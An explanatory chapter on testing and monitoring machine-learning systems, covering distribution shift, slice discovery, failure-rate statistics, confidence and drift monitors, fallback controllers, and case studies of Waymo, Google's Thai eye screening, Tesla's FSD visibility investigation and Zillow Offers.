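Engineers can test for distribution shift without collecting new data by splitting the data they have by site or by time. If five hospitals supplied the data, they can train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until they have left out each hospital once. Suppose the accuracies are 94%, 93%, 93%, 92% and 78%. The average is 90%, but the 78% is a better indication of how poorly the network might perform at a sixth hospital. To split by time, engineers can train a network on data up to the end of 2025 and test it on data from 2026. This measures how well it performs when conditions change over time, as they will after release. Both methods test only for differences that are already in the data.

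Engineers can test how a model handles a particular unfamiliar condition by withholding that condition from training. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this in *ControlledShifts* for trajectory prediction, which means forecasting where road users will go. They used about 45,000 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and trained five models, including a simple baseline that was given no information about the map or other road users. Each time, they withheld 15% of the scenes for the final test, choosing them in one of four ways.

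| Withheld scenes | Change in final position error | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Those with the most irrelevant road users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Those most critical for the car's safety | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Those with the most distinct road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The figures are the five models' average changes from validation scenes like those in training to the final test. The position error is the distance between the actual end of a path and the nearest of six predictions. A "collision" is a prediction that passes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path, so no real or simulated car crashed. In the scenes with many irrelevant road users, the researchers deleted those users before the test. Ideally, this would not have affected the predictions.

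Results on the random split showed almost no sign of these losses. The safety-critical scenes were the mildest of the three shifts by position error, but they were the only ones where the collision rate rose. Percentage changes can also mislead. Of the models tested on those scenes, AutoBot had the largest percentage rise in collision rate, 45%, but its rate went only from 2.2% to 3.2%. Wayformer's rate rose by 27%, to 6.6%.

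Safety-critical scenes are harder for any model, even one trained on them, so part of the 25.6% reflects difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. To separate the two, engineers can add some of the critical scenes to a second network's training data and test both networks on the rest. Navarro and colleagues also attribute all the differences to the shift, but they trained each model only once per split, and the experiments with random seeds suggest that retraining with a different seed could have noticeably changed the results on the withheld scenes.

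People can only withhold conditions from training if they think of them. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to search for the region of a dataset whose removal from training worsened predictions most. They applied it to 40 datasets of numerical records, not images, but the idea could help wherever engineers can describe their data by a few measurable conditions.

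New data from elsewhere are a stronger test, because they bring differences that nobody designed. The X-ray networks described earlier lost accuracy when tested at hospitals that had supplied none of their training images. Independent tests of several products on the same new data are especially useful to buyers, because tests that each maker runs on different patients can't show how the products compare. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes two such independent tests of systems that examine photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In one, seven systems examined 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans, and their sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that they caught, ranged from 51% to 86%. In the other, eight systems approved for sale in Europe examined images from 201,438 screening visits in London. All eight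 caught at least 95.8% of cases of the most advanced form of the disease, but their false-alarm rates among people with no visible disease ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%.

### A field trial in Thailand

A test on stored images leaves out the people who take the images and act on the results. Google's trial of an eye-screening network in Thailand included them. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images away for grading, which can take up to ten weeks. Google's deep network could grade an image in less than ten minutes with over 90% accuracy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

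Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the network. The visits took place over eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The network had learned from high-quality scans, and its designers had programmed the system to reject any image below a quality threshold to keep its answers accurate. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images without giving a result.

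Patients whose images the software rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses lost time retaking photographs, and some thought the rejected images showed no disease and the referrals were unnecessary. The software also had to send each image over the internet, and one nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours on a slow connection.

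Earlier tests were unlikely to reveal this. One large test of such a network on Thai patients used 25,326 images, all of them good enough to grade, so it could not measure the rejection rate in a busy clinic. Accuracy figures that leave out rejected images don't account for that rate either. If a system rejects a fifth of all images and grades 95% of the rest correctly, only 76% of all images get a correct answer.

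The network performed well at diagnosis. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. For disease that threatened sight, the network's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the same images. It was about as good as the specialists at identifying people without such disease. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, including those whose images could not be graded. Retinal Physician reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in this study, a range wide enough to suggest that local conditions had a large effect.

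Whether the rejections are a defect depends on the requirement. A system can decline to judge a dark photograph and still meet a requirement that limits only wrong diagnoses, but it may fail one that also calls for four out of five patients to get a same-day answer. The trial shows that a requirement for a screening system needs both limits. It did not show that patients kept more of their sight, and *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in the same journal, lists better attendance at follow-up appointments among the benefits that the study left unproven.

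### Weak slices behind a good average

Suppose a network is right in 98% of cases overall but only 60% of cases in a slice that makes up 3% of the data. In a test of 10,000 cases the counts would look like this:

| | Cases | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slice | 300 | 120 | 60% |
| Everything else | 9,700 | 80 | 99.2% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

The slice supplies 60% of all the errors, yet a perfect record on it would raise the total only from 98% to 99.2%. An engineer who suspects the slice can simply count its errors separately. Slice discovery is for weaknesses that nobody suspects, and it usually goes as follows:

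1. Run the network on labelled cases that were not part of its training, and record its errors.
2. Describe each case by a list of numbers, usually taken from inside a network, so that similar cases have similar lists.
3. Group the cases that have similar lists and similar errors.
4. Work out what the cases in each group have in common.
5. Collect new cases that fit the description, and measure the error rate on them.

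Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, apply this to networks that work in two stages. The first stage estimates whether an image shows certain concepts, such as a medium-sized bird or a lake, and the second predicts the species group from those estimates alone. The method finds the concepts that most affect the network's wrong answers, groups the errors by the network's estimates for those concepts, and lists the concepts that best characterise each group.

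The researchers tested the method on four image datasets with known weaknesses. They measured precision at ten, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the known weak slice. For one way of training the networks, the method scored between 0.83 and 1.00, while an older method, Domino, scored between 0.41 and 0.86. The method also found a weakness that the researchers had not planted. A network that had to add the two digits in an image regularly mistook a 3 on the right for a 2. The main limitation is that people or software must first label the concepts. The method cannot identify wheelchairs as the problem, for example, if they are not among the labelled concepts.

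Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, looked for failures in chest X-ray classifiers without needing to see inside the network. They trained each classifier with one of three deliberate weaknesses, then grouped the test cases by the image, the doctor's written report, the technical record of how the image was taken, or a combination of these. The table gives the average precision at ten. The last column gives the share of weak-slice cases among all the classifier's errors, which is what an engineer would see without grouping.

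| Planted weakness | Image only | Best combination | No grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices linked to the absence of a collapsed lung | 0.57 | 0.64 (image and technical record) | 0.47 |
| Very few side views of enlarged hearts | 0.62 | 0.91 (technical record) | 0.30 |
| Wrong labels on 30% of frontal views with a finding | 0.67 | 0.74 (report and technical record) | 0.67 |

The method worked best for the side views, as expected, since the technical record includes the view. It helped little with wrong labels, where half of the combinations did no better than no grouping. Grouping by the technical record alone worked best for side views, but on wrong labels more than half of those runs produced no usable group. An engineer therefore cannot know which information to group by without knowing what kind of weakness to expect.

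### False finds

Both studies match each known weakness to whichever discovered group fits it best, so a method can score well even if most of its other groups are meaningless. An engineer looking for an unknown weakness can't check the groups this way and must judge which ones reflect real weaknesses.

Some groups will have high error rates by chance. Suppose a network makes errors at random, at a rate of 2%, and a program examines 200 groups of 50 cases each. The average group contains one error. But each group has a 1.8% chance of containing four or more, so on average three or four of the 200 will show an error rate of at least 8%, four times the average, even though the network is no worse on those groups. The risk of such false findings is higher in practice, because the program forms its groups by looking for errors.

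For safety work, it usually makes more sense to keep a low threshold for suspicion and test each suspect group on new cases than to demand stronger evidence as the number of groups grows. If the error rate on another 200 cases falls back to 2%, the first result was probably chance. A stricter threshold would miss too many real problems. To keep the chance of even one false find among the 200 groups below 5%, the engineer would have to ignore any group with fewer than seven errors, and would then miss a group with a true error rate of 8% about nine times out of ten. A false find leads to some extra testing, but a missed problem may lead to a death.

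Methods can also include their own checks. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes weaknesses of an object detector, such as failing to detect bicycles that lie on the ground. A second model rates how well each object fits the description, and the method keeps the proposal only if errors become more common as the fit improves. This test is sensible because a real weakness should be worse in clearer examples. But in its standard form, the method calculates the trend in many overlapping subsets and keeps the steepest one, which makes a trend more likely to appear by chance.

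On the researchers' own collection of detector failures, the method reached a precision at ten of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. Before the test, however, they replaced every output outside the known weak slices with the correct answer. This removed the scattered errors that cause false finds, so the result gives little indication of how many false finds the method would produce in ordinary use.

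### How many trials without a failure are enough

Slice discovery needs errors to work with. A system that must fail less than once in 100,000 cases may make no errors at all in a test, and the engineer then has to decide what that proves. If the failure probability is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result satisfies

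$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Testing 1,000 cases without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below about 0.3%. To support the limit of 1 in 100,000 derived earlier for missed pedestrians, engineers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 474,000 trials in total.

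A system that only just meets the limit, with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. A system with half that failure rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. Makers therefore need a system that is comfortably better than the limit, or a much longer test. They may also be tempted to adjust the software after a failure and try again. If ten versions are each exactly at the limit, and each gets its own test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

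The rule fails if the trials are not independent, as with the near-duplicate video frames discussed earlier. If the 300,000 trials are images from 1,000 clips, each showing one pedestrian whom the network detects either throughout or not at all, there are at most 1,000 independent trials. A test with no failures then supports a limit of 0.3%, which is 300 times too high. If many of the pedestrians were filmed on the same street or the same rainy evening, the number of independent trials is even lower.

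Distribution shift is a more serious problem, because more trials under the same conditions don't correct for it. If all 300,000 trials took place by day, they put no limit on the failure rate at night. Rare groups are hard to test even when the trials match the conditions of use. If one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, the test includes about 30 wheelchair users, and detecting all of them shows only that the network misses fewer than about 10% of wheelchair users. A limit of 1 in 100,000 for this group would take 300,000 trials with wheelchair users. Since nobody can stage that many, engineers have to combine smaller tests with other evidence, such as a second sensor that fails for different reasons, or a speed limit near people.

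### Safer than people on average

Cars eventually encounter far more cases on the road than in any test. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. This record might suggest that the cars are not defective.

There is a good case for this. The figure counts injuries on real roads, so it covers the whole system, including the sensors, the braking and the software's recovery from missed detections. A test of the network alone would also count wrong outputs that hurt nobody. Human drivers also fail systematically, for instance when they are drunk or tired, and nobody requires them to be faultless before they drive. Over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have had 18, so keeping the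 cars off the road until they had no known weakness would mean accepting 82 more injury crashes.

But an average over all driving can also hide poor performance in a rare condition. Suppose that, of the 100 human crashes, 95 happen in ordinary traffic and 5 in a rare condition, such as flooded streets. If the automated cars have 8 crashes in ordinary traffic and 10 in the rare condition, they have 82% fewer crashes than people overall but twice as many in the rare condition. These numbers are invented, but such a gap is plausible. Waymo's flood recall, described earlier, came when its overall record was already good.

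The average also includes miles driven on earlier versions of Waymo's software, and a fault introduced by the latest update has had few miles in which to appear. The data come from the cities, weather and road types where the cars drove, so they are weaker evidence about a city with snow. Waymo also carried out the analysis itself, and its comparison with human drivers has to allow for the kinds of road and for minor crashes that people never report. The 82% gap is large enough that moderate errors in the comparison would probably not reverse it, though they could change its size.

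Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the evidence on them is weaker. By the rule of three, even 270 million miles without a death would only show that a fleet's death rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is close to the overall rate on US roads, which is roughly 1.

Whether to allow robotaxis is a separate question from whether they have defects, and the argument conflates the two. A city deciding whether to allow them can reasonably compare them with the drivers they replace, and Waymo's record is strong evidence in their favour on that comparison. An engineer looking for a defect has to compare the car with its requirements, which should include limits for particular conditions and groups of people as well as an overall rate. If a car drives into floodwater, the alternative is usually the same car with that fault corrected, so a low crash rate elsewhere is no reason to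 leave the fault in place.

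## Noticing in operation that conditions have changed

Tests before release cover only the conditions that engineers could find or imagine, and conditions keep changing afterwards. Monitoring a system in use involves two tasks on very different timescales. A car that enters a fog bank has to detect within a fraction of a second that its network cannot handle the images. A firm that prices houses with a model has to notice within weeks that its prices no longer fit the market, even though it may never come across an unusual house.

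### Recognising an input the network cannot handle

The simplest monitor uses the network's confidence. A classifier gives each class a probability, and the monitor rejects any case where the highest probability is below a threshold, such as 0.9. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that the network is right in 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9. To measure calibration, engineers group held-out cases by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy.

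| Average confidence | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7,000 | 97% |
| 0.90 | 2,000 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 50% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of cases in each group *b*:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big| = 0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.044$$

This network is overconfident in every group. The logarithmic loss encourages overconfidence, because once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss further only by giving the correct answers higher probabilities.

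A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant *T* before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the lowest loss on held-out cases. With two classes and *T* = 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The correction brings the probabilities closer to the network's actual accuracy, but with two classes it leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so a network that was more confident about a poster than about a real pedestrian will still be more confident about the poster.

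Good calibration on held-out cases is also little evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones. A network trained to recognise only cars, pedestrians and bicycles has to divide its probability among those three when it is shown a kangaroo. It may be most confident about the inputs least like its training data. Suppose a network with one input *x* gives a pedestrian the probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻²ˣ), and *x* ran from −3 to 3 in training. At *x* = 10, the training data give no basis for confidence, yet the probability differs from 1 by only two in a billion. Attackers can exploit this weakness. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, note that changes to an image too small for people to see can make a network give a wrong answer with very high confidence. And when a detector misses a pedestrian, it reports no confidence for that person,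 so a confidence threshold cannot catch the error.

**Distance in feature space** is a measure of how unusual an input looks to the network. Engineers record the feature vector that one of the last layers produces for every training image. For a new image with vector *a*, they calculate the distance from the training average μ, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

$$d = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

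Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training vectors. Suppose there are two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. If an image differs from the average by 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, it is 2 standard deviations away in the first and 5 in the second, so *d* = √(4 + 25) ≈ 5.4. The unadjusted distance is only about 2.1, which understates how unusual the second value is.

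This method depends on features that the network learned for another purpose. If the training data contained no wheelchair users, the network may never have learned to represent a wheelchair, and an image of one on a dark road can produce almost the same features as an image of the empty road. The distance is then small, so the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor may also raise an alarm about a bus with new advertising, even though the network can handle that image well.

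**Disagreement between models** uses the fact, described earlier, that copies trained with different random seeds can behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers train several copies and compare their answers. If four copies all give a probability of 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous, and more training data of the same kind may not help. If two copies give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but the training data did not settle the answer. The following measure separates the two cases:

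$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

It is 0 for the ambiguous image and about 0.64 for the other one. Running four networks takes about four times as much computing as running one. If all four miss the same wheelchair user, they agree completely, so comparing their outputs does not reveal the error.

Checking a camera against radar or lidar avoids some shared blind spots, because these sensors respond to different physical properties. Suppose a camera misses 1% of obstacles and reports phantom obstacles in 0.1% of empty scenes, while a radar misses 5% and reports phantoms in 0.5%. If their errors are independent, the overall error rates depend on how the software combines their outputs.

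| Rule | Missed obstacles | Phantom obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Brake if either reports an obstacle | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| Brake only if both do | 6% | 0.0005% |

Adding a sensor can make a car safer or more dangerous. In fog, the camera might miss 40% of obstacles and the radar 5%. A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle would then miss 2%, if the two sensors' misses were independent. Software can also use the radar only to check the camera, slowing the car and warning the driver if the radar repeatedly detects something the camera does not. Even without a second sensor, a program can measure an image's contrast, sharpness and share of overexposed pixels.

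All these monitors need an alarm threshold, and most of their alarms will be false because unfamiliar inputs are rare, just as real guns are rare in the images a weapon detector checks. If one image in 1,000 is too foggy to use, and a monitor catches 90% of the foggy images but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only 8% of its alarms will be correct. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged images in a row, as they can with phantom stop signs. At ten images per second, eight flags in a row take at least 0.7 seconds from first to last, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 21 metres.

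### What the system does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system can then do something safer. A program that reads scans can send a case to a doctor, but a moving car has to keep driving until it stops, so it needs a second way to control itself.

Engineers first developed the Simplex architecture to try out new controllers safely. It pairs a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted with a simple, safe one, and a safety monitor switches to the safe controller when the main one becomes unsafe. Nesti and colleagues use a neural network as the high-performance controller. They run it under Linux, in a separate virtual machine from the monitor and the safe controller, so those two should keep working if the network's side crashes, suffers a cyber-attack or responds slowly.

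The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still bring the machine back under control. One of the paper's two test systems is a Furuta pendulum, a pole balanced upright at the end of a rotating arm. The safe controller can rebalance the pole from only some combinations of angle and speed. Engineers can use the equations of motion to calculate a region of these combinations from which recovery is certain, and the monitor disconnects the network before the pole leaves it. The usual method of calculation finds only part of the true region, so the monitor may disconnect the network earlier than necessary.

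The other test system was a small rover with a camera and lidar. Nobody could write equations covering every unsafe situation it might meet, so the researchers gave it a safety envelope, which can limit its speed and how close it gets to obstacles. In both systems, the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component.

For a car, part of such an envelope follows from its stopping distance. With speed *v*, a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *b*,

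$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 72 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 39 metres to stop. If fog reduces the distance at which it can detect an obstacle to 30 metres, it has to slow to about 62 km/h. A monitor that enforces this rule needs a trustworthy estimate of the sensors' current range, but it doesn't have to detect whether an image is unusual for the network.

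The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. If the same threshold triggers both switches, small fluctuations can make the car alternate between controllers, and Nesti and colleagues warn that this alternation can itself make a machine unstable. One remedy is to use two thresholds, for instance switching to the safe controller when visibility falls below 60 metres and back only when it exceeds 90 metres.

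The experiments are good evidence that the design works for a pole and a rover. They do not test the confidence, distance or disagreement checks described above, which the researchers leave for future work. Driving on a road is also harder because stopping is not always safe. For example, a car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may be hit from behind.

Many systems use a person as the safe controller, and people need time to take over. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking will need about 150 metres to stop from 108 km/h at the same deceleration. The alert therefore has to come at least five seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, and with only one second's warning the driver would not even start braking before the crash.

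### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

An open US investigation concerns this combination of a visibility monitor and a human fallback. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also developed a degradation detection system, meant to recognise when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver, and sent it to cars as a software update.

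The road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened the investigation on 17 October 2024, and it initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened in sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions while FSD was in use. In one crash, the car killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead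 or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

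The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during some periods. A company whose records don't reliably show which crashes involved its system cannot tell how often its monitor fails. The public documents also don't give the distance that cars drove on FSD in poor visibility, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

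NHTSA's next request for information, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), covers much of what an engineer would check in a monitor. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the datasets for two versions of the detection software. It also asks for the thresholds, the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections, and the time between the first appearance of an obstruction and the alert. Tesla must also say what it changed to reduce false alarms and false braking, and whether those changes caused more missed detections. In 2024 Tesla had changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks for any studies of how this affected drivers.

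These questions suggest that the monitor is itself a trained model. The public documents do not show whether it is a deep network, or whether missing data, a training error or poor generalisation explains any of the crashes.

Tesla's main answer is that the driver is responsible. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, about a separate investigation of FSD, describes the company's argument that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. But Tesla has also advertised the system's abilities in bad conditions. The public statements in NHTSA's letter include a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, had already asked Tesla how it reconciled its manuals with conflicting public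 statements. According to the July letter, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had become too difficult for FSD.

Tesla also defends the cameras themselves. According to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Announces 2025 Q1 Numbers* (2025), Tesla said in April 2025 that, before the usual processing, its software analyses the count of photons reaching the camera, so glare blinds the cameras less than the picture on the screen suggests. This is a plausible remedy for glare, but less obviously one for fog and dust, which obscure the view before the light reaches the camera.

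Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than information and that cameras alone are safer. He conceded that adding high-resolution radar to cameras would be better still, but said none existed when Tesla made the decision. The argument cannot be settled in general because, as the table of sensor rules shows, whether a second sensor helps depends on how reliable it is and how the software uses it. Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and in its July letter NHTSA asks for all the tests and communications behind it. Electrek infers from the document that Tesla knew about a safety gap and a fix for it, but the contents are not public and the title alone is poor evidence of that.

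NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its 24 answers, including those on the radar document and the individual crashes. Outsiders may learn little from the answers, because Tesla has asked for its earlier submissions to remain confidential. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall or end without one. NHTSA calls the detection system's failure an "alleged defect", and none of these documents contains a finding that the defect exists.

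### Noticing that the cases have drifted

A monitor that checks one input at a time can miss a gradual change, or drift, because each input may look ordinary. Engineers detect drift by comparing recent inputs as a group with those from an earlier period, usually the training period or the first weeks after release.

Input statistics are available immediately. Suppose that 12% of a detector's images normally come from night driving and it receives 1,000 independent images a day. By the formula given earlier for test accuracy, the daily share has a standard error of about 1.03 percentage points. An alarm set at three standard errors goes off when the share rises above 15.1% or falls below 8.9%. With a million images a day, the same alarm goes off at a change of a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly matters. Engineers with plenty of data should therefore also require the change to be large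 enough to affect safety or cost. If they watch 200 unrelated statistics using only the three-standard-error rule, they will get a false alarm about every two days.

The same method works for the network's outputs. If a pedestrian detector normally reports someone in 4% of images and the share falls to 2% in the week after a camera replacement, the operator should check the images even if there have been no injuries.

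Neither kind of statistic reliably reveals a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, as when house prices fall but the houses stay the same. To see that its model's prices are wrong, a firm has to compare them with actual sale prices.

Those outcomes arrive late. If a firm resells a house four months after buying it, today's sales show how good its prices were four months ago, and it has bought four months' worth of houses since. Early results can also look better than the final ones, because attractive houses tend to sell quickly while overpriced ones stay unsold. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Engineers can reduce the delay by paying for labels on a small random sample of new cases or by finding an early sign of the outcome, such as how many offers sellers accept.

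Once outcomes arrive, a cumulative sum finds small, lasting changes sooner than a check on single days. Let *z*_t be the average pricing error on day *t*, measured in standard deviations of its normal daily variation. The running total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

With *k* = 0.5, the total tends to fall back towards zero on an ordinary day. If the average error rises to one standard deviation, the total grows by about 0.5 a day and reaches an alarm threshold of 5 after about ten days. If daily errors are independent and normally distributed, the rule gives a false alarm about once in 930 days. An alarm for any single day above three standard deviations has a similar false-alarm rate, one in 740 days, but takes 44 days on average to detect the same change.

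The alarm threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A false alarm may waste an analyst's morning, while ten more days of wrong prices may cost millions. Engineers need to find the cause of a change before they retrain the network. If a broken camera caused it, retraining would teach the network to accept bad images.

### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, a US property website, lost hundreds of millions of dollars on Zillow Offers, a service that from 2018 bought houses directly from owners, then repaired and resold them. To make a profit, Zillow had to predict what each house would sell for several months later.

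On 2 November 2021 the company told shareholders that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down the value of its houses by about $304 million in the third quarter, because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. According to its annual report, the segment containing the business lost about $881 million in 2021, including operating costs and other expenses as well as write-downs.

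Zillow blamed forecast error. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, wrote in a letter that prices were far less predictable than the company had expected, and that a larger business would make its earnings too volatile. Zillow had started using a neural network for its public price estimates in June 2021, but the letter does not show that a deep network made the forecasts behind these purchases.

House prices had also risen at a record pace after the first months of the pandemic, and the rise slowed in the second half of 2021. A model trained on the boom would tend to overestimate prices after the slowdown. But Opendoor, Zillow's largest competitor, faced the same national slowdown and kept buying homes without a comparable write-down that quarter, so the slowdown alone does not explain Zillow's write-down.

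Management decided how much to stake on the forecasts. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032, so it was committing money to new houses much faster than it could learn from sales whether its prices were right. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had raised the model's prices to buy more houses. If so, part of the overpayment was deliberate, and better forecasts would not have removed it. The filings don't divide the losses between the three explanations.

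A buyer can lose money even if its model has no bias and the market doesn't move, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose a firm's offers are 5% too high or 5% too low equally often. Sellers know their own houses well and accept 80% of the high offers but only 20% of the low ones. Of 1,000 offers, 500 are high and 500 are low, so the firm buys 400 houses at 5% too much and 100 at 5% too little. Its average overpayment is

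$$\frac{400 \times 5\% - 100 \times 5\%}{500} = 3\%$$

On houses worth $300,000 each, that is $9,000 per house. A test of the model on all 1,000 houses would show an average error of zero. The firm has to measure the error on the houses it bought, and should do so before it expands.

Lowering every offer by three percentage points does not simply cancel the loss, because it also changes which offers sellers accept. The offers are now 2% too high or 8% too low. If sellers accept 65% of the high offers and 10% of the low ones, the firm still overpays by about 0.7% on average and buys only 375 houses instead of 500. A manager with a target for the number of purchases will be tempted to raise the offers again.

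A falling market makes the selection worse. If prices drop by 4% before the model's estimates reflect the fall, the original offers become about 9% too high or 1% too low. Suppose sellers now accept 95% of the high offers and 45% of the low ones. The average overpayment rises from 3% to 5.8%, but resales won't confirm this for months. The share of offers that sellers accept rises at once, from 50% to 70%. A sales team might see this as success, so the firm needs a rule, agreed in advance, to stop making new offers after an unexplained rise in acceptances until somebody has checked the prices.

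## Investigating a failure and checking the repair

After a failure is discovered, the operator has to keep it from hurting anyone while engineers look for the cause. The engineers then have to show that their repair also works on cases other than the ones that prompted it.

### From the first report to the cause

The first step is to contain the failure, which an operator can do before knowing its cause. If a car has passed a stopped school bus, for example, the operator can keep the fleet away from school buses or go back to the previous version of the software. Going back is quick if the failure began with an update, but the old version may have faults that the update removed.

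Engineers also have to preserve the evidence before the next update replaces it. They need the raw sensor data, the exact code and weights that were running, the maps and settings, and any messages between the car and remote staff. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, NHTSA asked for the software version in each incident and for video from at least 30 seconds before a violation until 30 seconds after it. It also asked for a rendering of the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for other road users, because street video cannot show whether the software predicted that the bus was about to move.

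The next step is to reproduce the failure by running the preserved version on the recorded data. If it makes a different decision, something is missing from the record, such as a delay caused by an overloaded computer. Once the failure recurs reliably, engineers can change one thing at a time. They can run the previous version on the same recording, and if that version keeps the car stopped, one of the changes between the two versions probably caused the failure. If there are 16 changes, they can find the one responsible in four runs by undoing half of the remaining possibilities each time, provided that a single change causes the failure.

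Engineers can also replace one component's output with the correct value. Suppose a bus is about to pull out, but the prediction software fails to predict this and the car drives on. If the car stays stopped when they correct the prediction by hand, the failure depended on the wrong prediction. If it still drives on, there is a fault elsewhere, probably in the software that chooses the car's path.

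Engineers then search the fleet's records for similar cases, defining them more broadly than the original incident. NHTSA's letter covers cars that pass a school bus while it is preparing to load passengers, loading them or finishing, or while its stop arm is out. NHTSA also asks how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Engineers need that number to calculate a failure rate, and it is hard to tell whether a repair worked without knowing the failure rate before it.

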